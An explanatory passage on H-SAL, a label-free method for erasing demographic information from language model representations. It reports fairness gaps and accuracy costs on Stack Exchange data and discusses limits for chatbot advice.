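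Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL on four communities of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users can write short profiles. A classifier predicted from a language model's representations whether an answer was helpful. The researchers compared how often it recognised helpful answers from users grouped by display name, gender, country, reputation on the site and level of activity. The table shows some of the gaps between groups in percentage points, averaged over three language models.

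| Community and attribute | No erasure | SAL, with attribute labels | H-SAL, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics, reputation | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Super User, display name | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| English, country | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| English, activity | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of community and attribute, and tied in two. Part of its advantage may come from deleting more, since it removed 50 directions while SAL removed a number that depended on the attribute. But the choice of directions also mattered, because deleting 50 random ones usually changed the gaps only slightly.

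H-SAL reduced the classifier's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The task was difficult and guessing would be right half the time, so these losses are larger than they sound. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, which is a loss of about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

H-SAL is attractive for chatbots because it could remove topics that act as proxies. People's profiles mention their jobs, degrees, home towns and interests, so the directions it deletes would probably include some of the differences in subject matter that Bassignana and colleagues found between classes. But it would delete those directions whether or not they had anything to do with class. For example, a developer using only self-descriptions couldn't remove class while keeping a user's profession, which a chatbot needs to give good career advice.

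H-SAL can also miss whatever people leave out of their profiles. Suppose a feature of a user's text has a correlation of *a* with a feature of their self-description, which in turn has a correlation of *b* with the attribute. The correlation between the text and the attribute must then be at least

a · b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, this minimum is 0.62, so deleting the text feature is certain to remove something related to the attribute. If both are 0.6, the minimum is −0.28, and the text feature may be uncorrelated with the attribute. H-SAL could then delete useful information without removing the attribute.

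Shao and colleagues did not test class, education or age, and they did not test chatbots' advice. Education may be the most promising of the three because people often mention their degrees in a profile. Few mention their income, so H-SAL would have to remove it through other clues, such as job titles and hobbies.
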